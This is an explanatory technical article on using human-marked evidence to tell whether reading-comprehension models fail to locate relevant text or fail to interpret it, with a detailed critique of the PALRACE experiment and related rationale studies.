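# Using human-marked evidence to tell whether reading-comprehension models fail to find the relevant text or fail to interpret it

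## Two ways to get a reading question wrong, and how marked evidence separates them

In reading comprehension, a standard test of language software, a program answers a question about a passage. When the answer is wrong, the program may have missed the relevant part of the passage, or it may have found that part and drawn the wrong conclusion. Better search would help with the first fault and better reasoning with the second, so it is useful to know which occurred. To find out, an experimenter can give the program only the words that people have marked as answering the question and see whether the mistake goes away.

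An invented passage shows both faults:

> The ferry to Holm leaves at nine on weekdays. Anna reached the harbour at half past eight on Monday and bought a ticket. A storm had closed the island's pier during the night, so the harbour master cancelled every crossing until noon. Anna went home and telephoned her sister.

Why did Anna not take the nine o'clock ferry?

- A. She arrived after it had left.
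- B. It could not dock at the island.
- C. The storm had damaged it.
- D. Her sister asked her to come home.

The answer is B. A model that picks D has probably missed the third sentence and relied on the fourth. A model that picks C has probably found the text about the storm but misread it, since the storm closed a pier and didn't harm any boats.

A *human rationale* is the words, sentences or regions of a text that human readers marked as the evidence for answering a question. Many papers call it gold evidence. Here a reader would mark the third sentence, or perhaps "storm", "closed", "pier" and "cancelled" if the instructions allow only a few words. *Locating* means finding the part of the text that bears on the question, and *interpreting* means drawing the right answer from that part once it is found. So D is a locating failure and C an interpreting failure. Tests of human readers separate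 the same skills: in the 2018 round of PISA, the international survey of 15-year-olds, about 25% of reading tasks measured "locating information" and about 45% "understanding", according to the OECD's *How does PISA assess reading?*

Accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly, gives C and D the same zero. Counts from a current system show how much that can hide. *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* (2026) describes a system that chooses which paragraphs to read before it answers, and the test questions came with labels for the paragraphs each one needs. Of 2,758 wrong answers, 1,510 came after the system had read every needed paragraph and 1,248 after it had missed at least one. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the underlying model, the system got 457 of 1,000 questions wrong on one benchmark, HotpotQA, and 398 of 1,000 on another, 2Wiki. Those scores are not far apart. Yet the system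 had missed a needed paragraph in 37% of its HotpotQA errors and in under 8% of its 2Wiki errors. (Some errors of both kinds are really right answers in unexpected wording, because the scoring demanded an exact match.)

Right answers can also mislead, because a model can sometimes produce them without reading the text. *Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Xia, 2026) describes two hypothetical systems that both score 0.60 with the text. Without it, the first scores 0.10 and the second 0.50, so the first owes much more of its score to reading.

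### How a model picks an option

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, that developers train on a great deal of text to predict missing or upcoming words. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of one task, such as thousands of exam questions with their answers. Models from around 2018 to 2020, such as BERT and RoBERTa, did poorly on multiple-choice reading questions without fine-tuning. Current large models can usually follow a written instruction for the task, sometimes with a few worked examples, and don't need fine-tuning for it.

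Researchers can get a multiple-choice answer from a model in more than one way. In *PALRACE*, a dataset of exam passages with marked words, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) joined the passage and question with each of the four options in turn, and the model computed a score for each combination. The softmax function then turned the four scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the option with the highest probability counted as the answer. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) instead adds up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model assigns to the successive words of each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

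With either method, the model always gives an answer, even when nothing in the passage has helped it. Guessing at random among four options gives the right answer a quarter of the time.

### The substitution test

The experimenter asks the same questions twice. In the full-passage condition the model gets the question and the whole text; call its accuracy F. In the gold-evidence condition it gets the human rationale in place of the text; call that accuracy G. (Papers also speak of the oracle condition.) Let C be a ceiling, either 100% or the accuracy of human readers. Then

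- loss from locating ≈ G − F
- loss from interpreting ≈ C − G

and the two losses add up to the whole shortfall, C − F. With F at 70%, G at 80% and C at 100%, the model loses 10 points to locating and 20 to interpreting. The reasoning, as Zou and colleagues put it, is that a model which already has the rationale has nothing left to search for, so its accuracy depends only on how well it interprets.

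If a model misses the storm sentence and would have misread it anyway, it answers wrongly in both conditions, and by convention the question counts entirely as an interpreting loss. G − F therefore measures the errors that supplying the evidence fixes, which may be fewer than the errors in which the model failed to find the relevant text.

The interpreting figure also depends heavily on the choice of C. *RACE* (Lai, Xie and colleagues, 2017) collected questions from English exams for Chinese pupils aged 12 to 18. Paid online workers answered 73.3% of a sample correctly. The researchers judged 94.5% of the questions to be valid, meaning unambiguous and with a correct answer, and used that share as the human ceiling. A model with G at 80% loses 20 points to interpreting if C is 100%, 14.5 points if C is the share of valid questions, and minus 6.7 points if C is the online workers' accuracy.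 A negative loss is meaningless, so human accuracy can't serve as the ceiling once a model beats the humans, as RoBERTa-large did in PALRACE.

Not everything in C − G is a misreading, either. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) classifies 2,588 failures by four small models that were given the right passage. Depending on the model, 61% to 100% of the failures were text with no meaningful connection to the passage. Refusals made up 24% of the largest model's failures; that model has seven billion parameters. These models wrote free-form answers. Multiple-choice scoring prevents refusals, but a model that ignores the evidence still picks an option, and if it picks wrong, the error looks the same as a misreading.

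### What the subtraction takes for granted

The test requires the rationale to be *sufficient*, meaning that the marked words alone are enough to reach the answer. If a reader marks only "cancelled every crossing until noon", the rationale omits the reason for the cancellation, and nobody could choose between B and C. The model's wrong answer would then count as a misreading even though the marking was at fault. An insufficient rationale lowers G, which makes the locating loss look too small and the interpreting loss too large.

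*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a collection of seven datasets with human rationales, defines a rationale as text that is sufficient to support the answer. It need not be comprehensive, that is, include all the support in the text. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (Carton and colleagues, 2020) treats whether people's markings are sufficient as an open question, and points out that sufficiency depends on the model that uses them. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) advises researchers to avoid human markings with low sufficiency when they evaluate models. The most direct way to check sufficiency is to have other people answer from the marked words alone.

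The rationale must also not give the answer away. Suppose a reader who has seen the four options and knows that B is right marks the word "island". If only option B contains that word, a program that merely matches words will pick B. This raises G, making it look as if the program only needed help finding the relevant text, even though it did not understand that text. One safeguard is to collect the markings before the readers see any options, as Zou and colleagues did.

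The last condition, and the hardest to meet, is that replacing the passage with the rationale must change nothing except the need to search. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) note that cutting a text down to its rationale often leaves incomplete, ungrammatical sentences, which make models behave irregularly. They measured how a model's confidence in the correct label changed after the cut, on tasks such as detecting hate speech. On the whole, BERT lost confidence and ModernBERT, a newer relative, gained it. So the same markings can lower G for one model and raise it for another, for reasons that may have little to do with search.

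The cut also removes the sentence about Anna's sister that makes answer D tempting. One can count this as help with locating, since a good locator would have ignored that sentence. But a shorter text may be easier to handle even for a model that had already found the evidence, and G − F includes that benefit too. Marked evidence may also omit a neighbouring sentence or another name for the same person that the full text supplies, which is why Xia warns that gold evidence is "not a guaranteed ceiling". F can then exceed G, making the estimated locating loss negative.

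### Fixed and broken questions

G − F is a difference between two averages, and the same difference can come from quite different sets of answers. Call a question *fixed* if the model gets it wrong with the whole passage and right with the evidence, and *broken* if the reverse happens. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right with the passage and 80 with the evidence. Here are two of the ways this can come about:

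| With the whole passage | With the evidence only | Case 1 | Case 2 | Usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | right | 70 | 62 | the model located and interpreted |
| wrong | right (fixed) | 10 | 18 | locating failed |
| right | wrong (broken) | 0 | 8 | the evidence left something out, or the model guessed |
| wrong | wrong | 20 | 12 | interpreting failed |

F counts the questions right in both conditions plus the broken ones. G counts the questions right in both conditions plus the fixed ones. The shared part cancels in the subtraction:

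G − F = share of questions fixed − share of questions broken

This gives 10 − 0 in Case 1 and 18 − 8 in Case 2. A reader who sees only the two averages would report a locating loss of 10 points in both cases, although the evidence rescued 18 answers in Case 2. The interpreting loss has a similar problem. With C at 100%, C − G is 20 points in both cases, but in Case 2 the model had answered 8 of those 20 questions correctly from the full passage. It is odd to call those 8 failures of interpretation, and the model got only the other 12 wrong both times.

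The two cases also differ in how well they rule out luck. If the evidence made no difference on average, a changed answer would be equally likely to go either way. Ten changes all in the same direction would then happen about once in 500 tries, and a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 8 would happen about once in 13.

Some changes are bound to be luck. If a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and guesses blindly among four options on the other 40, it scores 70 on average. If it guesses again on those 40, an average of 7.5 wrong answers become right and 7.5 right answers become wrong, even though the model and text are the same. Today's models can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, recommends comparing scores question by question and averaging over repeated runs. On a set of 164 programming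 problems, two models had to differ by about 11 points before the difference was statistically significant. Question-by-question comparison reduced this to 8 points, and adding repeated runs reduced it to between 2 and 4. The substitution test compares a model with itself on two inputs, so the same methods apply.

### Correcting for guesses

Blind guessing also inflates F and G themselves. Suppose a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses among four options on the rest. Its expected accuracy is p = k + (1 − k)/4, and solving for k gives

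k = (p − 0.25) / 0.75

An accuracy of 25% becomes 0 and 100% stays at 100%. In the running example, F falls from 70% to 60% and G from 80% to 73.3%, so the locating loss grows from 10 points to 13.3 and the interpreting loss from 20 to 26.7. The interpreting loss is still twice the locating loss because the formula multiplies both by the same factor. The correction matters more when tests differ in their number of options. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, uses the same formula but replaces 0.25 with one divided by the number of options.

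School examiners used this correction long before anyone tested language models. Their corrected score was R − W/(n − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong answers and n the number of options per question. With four options and no blanks, this is the formula above multiplied by the number of questions. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*, considers "correction for guessing" a bad name because the corrected scores do not approximate what people would have scored without guessing. For example, someone who knows none of the answers but can rule out one wrong option on each of 15 four-option questions will on average get 5 right and 10 wrong, for a corrected score of 1⅔.

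Language models have plenty of such partial knowledge. A model that has never seen the ferry passage may still rate a cancelled crossing as more likely than a summons from a sister. The no-passage condition measures this knowledge directly by giving the model only the question and the options. If N is the accuracy there, Xia computes (F − N)/(G − N), the fraction of the evidence's benefit that the model still gets from the full text. With F at 70% and G at 80%, the fraction is three quarters if N is 40% but only one half if N is 60%. When G is no higher than N, Xia discards the ratio because the evidence has produced no benefit.

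### Two other uses of the markings

An experimenter can also remove the human rationale from the passage and measure how far accuracy falls. Another method is to have the model quote its evidence, then compute evidence recall (the share of the human rationale that the model quotes) and evidence precision (the share of the model's quotations that lies in the human rationale). *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) combined both methods with the substitution test to check, for each wrong answer, whether the model had quoted the marked evidence and whether it still answered wrongly when given that evidence.

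## Five marked words per passage: the PALRACE experiment

PALRACE, short for Pruned And Labeled RACE, applies the substitution test to 800 questions from the Chinese school exams in RACE. Zou and colleagues released it in 2021 and revised it in 2022. They wanted to find out whether locating the relevant text or interpreting it limits the accuracy of reading models, and to give other researchers material for training models that can point to the reasons for an answer. The main models in the experiment, BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, date from 2018 and 2019, and current language models read far better. The design is still more relevant than the scores, and experiments on newer models run into many of the same difficulties.

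All 800 questions come from the high-school part of RACE, which is harder than the middle-school part. The paid workers Lai and colleagues tested got 69.4% of the high-school questions right and 85.1% of the middle-school ones. The workers also labelled the reasoning each question needed. By their labels, about 66% of the high-school questions needed only one sentence of the passage, 27% needed several sentences together, and 7% were ambiguous or had no answer in the passage.

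Two graduate students of English literature chose the questions for PALRACE. They corrected typos, confirmed the answers and checked that a reader could not easily guess them without the passage, a known weakness of RACE. Each question has its own passage of roughly 120 to 450 words. There are six types:

| Type | Questions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | 200 | "What is the first experiment aimed at?" |
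| Fact | 200 | "Who experienced the German occupation?" |
| Inference | 120 | "What did the writer's friend most probably complain about?" |
| Theme | 100 | "What is this passage mainly about?" |
| Title | 100 | "What is the best title for this passage?" |
| Purpose | 80 | "What is the main purpose of the passage?" |

Cause, fact and inference questions are *local* because their answers depend on a specific detail of the passage. Theme, title and purpose questions are *global* because they ask about the passage as a whole. Every question of a given global type has the same wording.

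### How the readers marked the words

A group of 179 Chinese university students with good English did the marking. Between 26 and 38 of them worked on each passage, depending on the type of question. Each student read the question and the passage, without the answer options, and marked up to five words that mattered for the answer.

At least a week later, the same students took a test. They saw the question, the four options and a masked passage in which a letter z stood in for every letter of every unmarked word. If a reader had marked five words in the third sentence of the ferry passage, that sentence would have looked like this:

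> z storm zzz closed zzz zzzzzz'z pier zzzzzz zzz zzzzz, zz zzz zzzzzzz zzzzzz cancelled zzzzz crossing zzzzz zzzz.

This is enough to choose "It could not dock at the island" over "The storm had damaged it". The students worked in pairs. Each marked words for half the questions and later answered all of them, half from their own marks and half from their partner's.

When the students marked the words, they knew about the test and knew that their bonus would depend on how well they did. This gave them a good reason to mark words that support an answer, but also a reason to mark words that give it away. For "Who experienced the German occupation?", the best word to mark is the person's name, which amounts to writing the answer down. Hiding the options does not prevent this, because the students had read the whole passage and worked out an answer. Their marks therefore reflect some interpretation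 of the text as well as finding the relevant part.

For each passage, Zou and colleagues then counted how many students had marked each word and kept the five words with the highest counts. These five words are the *word-level* rationale. The *sentence-level* rationale consists of the complete sentences that contain them, so that a model also gets some context.

### Could people answer from five words?

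A separate group of 25 people answered each question after reading the whole passage. Here is how they compare with the students who had only marked words:

| Type | Whole passage | Marked words | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 80.00% | 76.28% | −3.7 |
| Fact | 78.74% | 79.02% | +0.3 |
| Inference | 71.23% | 72.38% | +1.2 |
| Theme | 79.76% | 70.53% | −9.2 |
| Title | 77.80% | 67.25% | −10.6 |
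| Purpose | 78.75% | 65.02% | −13.7 |

Zou and colleagues conclude that human performance "did not strongly differ" between the two conditions and that the rationales are therefore sufficient. This is fair for the local questions, where average accuracy fell from 77.5% to 76.4%. But on the global questions it fell from 78.8% to 67.8%, an 11-point loss that is hard to call small when guessing would give 25%.

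The two groups also worked under different rules. *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* (Zou, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes an eye-tracking experiment on the same 800 questions, and its accuracies match those reported for the whole passage. Its readers had at most two minutes per passage, and their bonus for a right answer shrank from 1.5 to 0.5 yuan as time passed. They averaged 0.7 minutes per passage, reading at almost twice the normal speed of native speakers. They saw the options only after leaving the passage and could not go back to it. The students with marked words, by contrast, saw the options and the masked passage together.

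People were hurried and relied partly on memory when they reached 77.9% overall accuracy with the whole passage. Someone who could study the passage alongside the options would probably do better, in which case having only five words lowers accuracy by more than the table shows, perhaps for local questions too.

Memory could also have distorted the other column. Half of the answers from marked words came from the students who had marked them, and those students had read the full passage a week or more earlier. The eye-tracking paper describes a check by "a separate participant" and gives 75.9% for local questions and 67.6% for global ones. These figures are almost the same as the 76.4% and 67.8% above, so if they exclude the answers that students gave from their own marks, memory made little difference.

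### Marked sentences and three language models

The main experiment compares the whole passage with the sentence-level rationale. ALBERT is a variant of BERT that saves memory by reusing parameters in several layers. "Large" refers to the bigger of two versions of each model. The counts of wrong answers and the changes by question type follow from the accuracies that Zou and colleagues report.

| Model | Whole passage | Marked sentences | Wrong answers | Errors removed | Change on local questions (points) | Change on global questions (points) |
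|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 70.88% | 81.13% | 233 → 151 | 35% | +14.6 | +2.1 |
| ALBERT-large | 80.75% | 82.62% | 154 → 139 | 10% | +4.0 | −2.1 |
| RoBERTa-large | 88.75% | 89.25% | 90 → 86 | 4% | +1.7 | −1.8 |

The weakest model gained the most from the marked sentences. RoBERTa-large scored 18 points higher than BERT-large with the whole passage, but only 8 points higher with the marked sentences. Taken at face value, this means more than half of the gap between these two models came from how well they located the relevant text.

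With 100% as the ceiling, the substitution test attributes 10 points of BERT-large's shortfall to locating the relevant text and 19 to interpreting it. For RoBERTa-large, the figures are 0.5 and 10.8. Even BERT-large, which gained the most from the evidence, therefore lost almost twice as many points to interpreting as to locating. With the marked sentences, all three models scored higher than the people who had read the whole passage.

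The effect of the marked sentences varied by question type. They raised BERT-large's score from 62.5% to 80% on inference questions and from 67.5% to 85% on cause questions, and no other type gained more. Inference questions gained this much even though they seem to test mainly interpretation, since the reader has to draw a conclusion that the passage leaves unstated, so the name of a question type is a poor guide to which skill a model lacks. The marked sentences lowered scores on theme questions, from 94% to 84% for RoBERTa-large, from 88% to 83% for ALBERT-large and from 83% to 80% for BERT-large.

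### A model that never sees the question

Zou and colleagues also tried a much simpler method, built on GloVe word vectors. GloVe assigns every word a fixed list of 100 numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. To represent a passage, the method adds up the vectors of all its words. It does the same for each option and then picks the option whose total points in the direction closest to that of the passage:

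p = sum of v(w) over the words w in the passage

oᵢ = sum of v(w) over the words w in option i

choose the i with the largest p · oᵢ / (|p| |oᵢ|)

This calculation uses neither word order nor the question. Such a method is nearly useless on whole passages because the sum mixes the few relevant words with hundreds of irrelevant ones. In the eye-tracking paper, Zou and colleagues report 27.3% accuracy for a similar method that compares GloVe vectors word by word and 25.6% for one that compares only spelling, while blind guessing gives 25%.

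With the human rationale in place of the passage, the GloVe method performed as well as BERT-base, the smaller version of BERT, even though it had no access to the question. Any information about the question must therefore have come from people's choice of which words to mark. Once those words were marked, many questions could be answered by picking the option with the most closely related vocabulary.

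The GloVe method cannot interpret a sentence, yet it often succeeded in the gold-evidence condition. So, at least for the word-level rationale, marking the evidence removes much of the interpreting as well as the finding. An accuracy G from five words can therefore overstate how well a model would interpret those words in their sentences, and C − G then understates the interpreting loss.

### Does fine-tuning mainly teach a model to locate?

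Fine-tuning made a great difference to models that had to read whole passages. Averaged over the base versions of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, accuracy on the 800 questions was 37.08% before fine-tuning and 73% after it, according to the eye-tracking paper. (The models "before fine-tuning" in PALRACE had some training as well. A final layer turns the model's internal state into a score for each option, and the experimenters trained that layer while leaving the rest of the model as it was.)

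With marked evidence, the models without fine-tuning improved a great deal. They generally did best with the five words alone and worse with the full sentences around them. Zou and colleagues infer that these models have a very limited ability to pick out key information from a larger text. They also conclude that fine-tuning mainly improves the ability to locate key information, not the ability to "integrate a few key words" into an answer.

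This may well be right about a few key words, but it does not support a claim about interpretation in general. The GloVe result shows that choosing an answer option based on five key words often takes little more than word association, so fine-tuning had little to improve in that condition. A model could do well there even if it were very poor at following a sentence.

The drop from words to sentences could also reflect a failure to interpret the text. The marked sentences leave little to search through, since there are at most five and each contains a marked word. A model may do worse with them than with the bare words because it can't handle what full sentences add, such as negation or who did what to whom. If so, fine-tuning improved interpreting as well.

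An experimenter could separate the two explanations by showing the untuned model the full sentences with the five words highlighted, or a single marked sentence at a time. If the model has trouble only with finding the relevant text, its performance should recover. Zou and colleagues ran neither test. However, their later work on attention weights, the numbers that govern how strongly a model draws on each word, gives some support to the view that fine-tuning teaches a model to locate the relevant text.

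### Extra training in one condition only

A more serious problem affects the main comparison. Before testing a language model on marked evidence, Zou and colleagues trained it further on PALRACE itself, using ten-fold cross-validation. In each of ten rounds, they trained the model on 70% of the questions (560), used another 20% (160) to decide when to stop training, and tested it on the remaining 10% (80). Each question was tested once over the ten rounds.

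They describe this step only for the models that answered from rationales. For the passage condition they describe fine-tuning on RACE and nothing more. Zou and Ding (2021), in *Deep Neural Networks Evolve Human-like Attention Distribution during Reading Comprehension*, an early version of the eye-tracking study, specify that this fine-tuning used the training part of RACE, which has about 88,000 questions. The 800 PALRACE questions come from the test part, so the passage models had not trained on any of them. The comparison therefore changes two things at once, as BERT-large's results show:

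| Training | Tested on the whole passage | Tested on the marked sentences |
|---|---|---|
| RACE only | 70.88% | no result |
| RACE, then PALRACE questions in the same form as the test | no result | 81.13% |

The 10-point gain is the difference between two results in the table that differ in both evidence and training. Some of it may be due to the evidence and some to the additional training, and the two reported numbers aren't enough to separate these effects.

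BERT-large had already trained on 88,000 questions from the same exams, so another 560 are unlikely to have taught it much more about exam questions. They could easily have taught it to handle passages cut down to a few sentences, which look different from anything in RACE. It could also have learned the habits of the people who marked the passages, for instance that a name in the rationale of a "who" question is usually the answer.

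*Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* includes the kind of control that PALRACE lacks. For six datasets, its experimenters compared RoBERTa under three arrangements:

- train on full texts and test on full texts
- train on full texts and test on rationales
- train on rationales and test on rationales

The researchers expected the model to do best when trained and tested on full texts, since this loses no information and the two stages match. In four of the six datasets, at least one arrangement with rationales did better. Training the model on rationales, rather than only testing it on them, raised accuracy in four datasets, and in three of those the model then did better than with full texts. The effect of this additional training depends on the dataset and can be large.

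Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) explain in *What to Learn, and How* why both ways of testing are biased. A model trained only on full texts may behave erratically when most of the text is missing, so its accuracy understates the rationale's value. Training on rationales may instead teach the model to use clues in the marking that have nothing to do with meaning, so that its accuracy overstates the rationale's value. They found a clear case of this second problem in E-SNLI, a dataset in which a program judges whether one sentence follows from another. The people who marked its rationales had followed different instructions for different answers. With the unmarked words removed, an ordinary BERT did worse than with the full text, while a BERT that had also trained on rationales came close to 100%.

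The researchers suggest that the true value lies between the two results. PALRACE reports accuracy only for models trained on rationales, so by this reasoning its gains are upper estimates.

Even so, part of BERT-large's gain is probably real. Carton and colleagues also tested BERT on MultiRC, a reading dataset in which the model judges whether a proposed answer to a question is true or false. The rationales there are two to four complete sentences. Without additional training, BERT's accuracy rose from 68% with the full text to 74% with the marked sentences. On PALRACE, the GloVe method also had no additional training, because it only adds up ready-made word vectors, and it gained more than BERT-large did.

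The MultiRC figures also make it possible to calculate how many answers changed between the full text and the marked sentences, which PALRACE's averages do not. BERT answered 26% of the questions wrongly from the marked sentences, and it had answered 27% of those correctly from the full text. About 7% of all the questions therefore went from right to wrong. Since the net gain was 6 points, about 13% must have gone from wrong to right, roughly twice as many.

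### How many questions stand behind each number

The 800 questions are a sample of the exam questions that the experimenters could have used, and another sample would have given somewhat different scores. The standard error measures the typical size of this variation. For an accuracy p on n questions it is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

In PALRACE, it is 1.1 to 1.6 points for the overall accuracies (n = 800), 3.0 to 4.4 points for the 120 inference questions, and 3.4 to 4.9 points for the 80 purpose questions.

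Judging whether a gain could be due to chance requires the standard error of the difference between the two scores. Wang found that when two models answer the same questions, this standard error is usually about as large as that of a single score. If the same holds for one model given two kinds of input, BERT-large's overall gain of 10.3 points is more than six standard errors and its gain of 17.5 points on inference questions is about four, so chance is very unlikely to explain either. ALBERT-large's gain of 1.9 points is less than one and a half standard errors, below the two or so that researchers usually require.

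With marked sentences, RoBERTa-large answered four more of the 800 questions correctly, a gain of half a point. It got 4 more cause questions right, 1 more fact question, 4 more inference questions and 5 more title questions, but 10 fewer theme questions. At least 14 answers therefore changed from wrong to right, and at least 10 changed from right to wrong. Luck alone would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time, so the experiment gives no sign that marked evidence helps RoBERTa-large overall.

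The drop on theme questions is less certain. RoBERTa-large got 6 of the 100 wrong with the passage and 16 wrong with the marked sentences. Switching to the marked sentences corrected at most 6 answers, in which case it made 16 others wrong. Chance would produce a split that uneven about once in 19 tries. If the switch corrected none and made 10 wrong, that would happen by chance about once in 500 tries. The true probability lies between these two.

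Three models and six question types give 18 such comparisons, so one result at the 1-in-19 level would not be surprising. But the other two models also did worse on theme questions when given the evidence, and so did people. That makes a real effect more likely, although the models' results are not independent because all three read the same extracts.

These calculations leave out random variation in training. The evidence condition combines ten separately trained copies of each model, while the description of the passage condition mentions only one round of fine-tuning. Another round with a different random starting point would shift the scores somewhat, and Wang counts this variation as a separate source of noise.

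### The words people marked and the words models received

The human test and the model test used different evidence. In the human test, each student answered from one person's set of words, either their own or their partner's. The models got the five words with the most marks across all the students, or the sentences around them. Zou and colleagues do not report testing people on either version, so people's average score of 73.4% from marked words does not directly show how well they could answer from what the models received.

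Pooling the students' marks may have improved the evidence by removing one person's odd choices, but it may also have removed words needed to answer the question. Suppose a question needs two facts from different parts of a passage. Each student marks words for both facts, but nearly all of them choose the same words for the first, while their choices for the second vary widely. The five most-marked words then all relate to the first fact, so the pooled set is insufficient even though each student's own set was sufficient.

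Omitting words in this way can hurt performance. In their MultiRC experiments, Carton and colleagues deleted random words from the rationales and found that the rationales' advantage over the full text disappeared once about 40% of the words were gone. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. This is a reason to prefer the sentence-level rationale, which includes surrounding words that may supply what the five marked words lack.

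A reviewer of *Human attention during goal-directed reading comprehension relies on task optimization* objected to the limit of five words, because a question may depend on more than five. Zou and colleagues replied that pooling the students' marks makes the limit less restrictive. On average, 21.1 words per passage received at least one mark for local questions and 26.1 for global ones. This is a reasonable defence of the eye-tracking study, which scored each word by how many students had marked it. It does not apply to the PALRACE experiment, where the experimenters kept only the top five words.

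The reply also cites the human accuracies of 75.9% and 67.6% from marked words as a sign that five words can be enough, but it swaps the two figures. The article itself, in agreement with PALRACE, gives 75.9% for local questions and 67.6% for global ones. The error matters because the global questions are the ones for which five words fall short.

### Questions with no single place to look

A sample question in RACE asks for the best title of an article about holidays and weight. The article opens with the observation that many people worry about their weight at holiday time, then gives tips such as using a small plate and starting with soup. The options include "How to avoid weight gain over holidays" and "Do's and don'ts for keeping slim and fit". To choose between them, a reader has to judge whether holidays are the subject of the whole article or only the introduction to an article about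 staying slim. The evidence is spread over all the paragraphs. A student who marked "holidays", "weight" and "gain" would be reporting a conclusion about the article, and someone who saw only those words could not check it.

In the eye-tracking paper, Zou and colleagues found that the marked words for global questions tended to lie near the beginning of the passage, while those for local questions were spread fairly evenly. An opening sentence often states the topic, but readers can't tell from it whether the rest of the text keeps to that topic, so the opening alone is not enough to rule out wrong options that are too broad or too narrow.

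The models did better on global questions to begin with. Given the whole passage, BERT-large answered 79% of them correctly, compared with 67% of the local ones. A model that misses one sentence can still get the gist from the others, but a local question may depend entirely on that sentence.

For these reasons, the near-zero changes on global questions do not prove that the models located everything they needed. Cutting the passage down to a few sentences makes the search easier but also discards information, and G − F measures only the net effect. The human results give a rough idea of how much the lost information matters. With only the marked words, people scored about one point lower on local questions, so a model's gain there mostly reflects easier search, apart from the additional training. On global questions people scored 11 points lower, so a model could have benefited considerably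 from the easier search and still shown no gain.

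## Does the model attend to the words people marked?

The substitution test changes what a model reads and records how its answers change. In their 2023 *eLife* eye-tracking study of the same 800 questions, Zou and colleagues also examined the models' internal attention to see whether it fell on the words people had marked. If fine-tuning teaches a model to locate the relevant text, attention to those words should increase.

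### What an attention weight is

BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa are transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. A transformer represents each word as a list of numbers and revises these lists layer by layer. To revise the list at one position, it takes a weighted average of information from every position in the input. A word's *attention weight* is its share of that average:

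αⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ) / (sum of exp(q · kᵢ) over all positions i)

average = sum of αⱼvⱼ over all positions j

The model computes a query q from the position it is updating, and a key kⱼ and a value vⱼ from word j. The better q matches kⱼ, the more weight vⱼ gets in the average.

Each of the 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which make this calculation in parallel with different parameters, so a passage word has 144 weights for any one position. Zou and colleagues studied the weights for a special marker at the start of the input, because the models compute an option's score from the marker's final list of numbers.

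### The question relevance of a word

The *eLife* study scores each word in a passage using the sets of words that people marked. Another person tried to answer the question from each set alone, and the researchers discarded the set if the answer was wrong. If they kept M sets and K of those contain a word, the word's *question relevance* is K/M. Suppose 26 people mark the ferry passage, 20 of their sets let someone answer correctly, and 15 of those 20 include "storm". The relevance of "storm" is 15/20, or 0.75.

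In this check, 75.9% of answers to local questions and 67.6% of answers to global ones were right, but some of these were luck. If people guessed at random among the four options whenever they could not work out the answer, about 11% of the surviving sets for local questions and 16% for global ones survived because of lucky guesses, and the check removed three quarters of the insufficient sets.

### Attention before and after fine-tuning

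The researchers used linear regression to estimate how much each attention head's weights depended on a word's relevance to the question and on ordinary features such as its length, frequency and predictability. Attention in the shallow layers followed the ordinary features whether or not the model had been fine-tuned. In the deep layers it followed relevance to the question, but only in the fine-tuned models.

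Human readers showed a similar order. A word's relevance to the question affected how often they went back to it more than how long they first looked at it. When people read a passage without knowing the question, relevance had no significant effect on their reading time.

The models' attention weights also predicted how long people spent on each word. The correlation was about 0.3 for models with random parameters and 0.5 for models pre-trained to predict words but not fine-tuned. Fine-tuning raised it further for local questions but not for global ones. Local questions usually concern a specific part of the text, so an improvement in finding relevant text should appear on those questions.

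These results are consistent with the claim that fine-tuning teaches a model to locate the relevant text, but they don't prove it, because fine-tuning adjusts the whole network at once. The model may also have become better at interpreting the text, and the results don't show how much each skill contributed to the rise in accuracy from about 37% to 73%. The measurements also cover only the marker at the start of the input. Before fine-tuning, that marker had not been trained to collect the answer to an exam question, so an untuned model could have singled out the relevant words elsewhere in the network without the measurements detecting it.

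The models also read each option separately, but the analysis uses only the weights from the correct one. The GloVe result in PALRACE showed that marked words often resemble the correct option, so a model that only matched the option's vocabulary to the passage would attend to many marked words. Checking whether the model still attends to the storm sentence while processing a wrong option, such as "Her sister asked her to come home", would be more informative. Zou and colleagues also do not describe a comparison between questions the models got right and questions they got wrong, which is needed to diagnose a particular error.

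Word length is less of a worry. Marked words tend to be long, and the models split long words into several pieces. The researchers added together the weights of these pieces, so even uniform attention would give long words more weight. But the untuned models split words the same way, and their deep layers showed no sensitivity to relevance.

### Which words the answer depends on

A model can attend to a word without its answer depending on that word. In *A Framework for Rationale Extraction for Deep QA models*, Ramnath, Nema and colleagues (2021) measured this dependence with integrated gradients. The method starts with the numbers that represent a word all set to zero and moves them to their real values in 50 small steps. At each step, it calculates how much a slight change in those numbers would alter the model's score for its answer. The word's importance is the average over the steps.

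The researchers tested BERT and three other networks from 2016 to 2018 on SQuAD, a collection of questions about Wikipedia articles in which every answer is a phrase from the passage. They deleted words from the passage, starting with the most important, until the model gave a wrong answer, and treated the deleted words as the model's rationale. For 500 questions, they compared this rationale with the words marked by pairs of people, who had been told not to mark only the answer. Precision and recall are calculated as they are for quoted evidence, with the deleted words in place of the quotations.

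The paper's abstract gives a precision of about 40–80% and a recall of 6–19%. The detailed results are different, and they depend heavily on whether the answer phrase itself counts:

| Model | Precision, with answer | Recall, with answer | Precision, without answer | Recall, without answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 94.9% | 17.5% | 22.8% | 5.1% |
| BiDAF | 85.8% | 19.8% | 29.4% | 8.7% |
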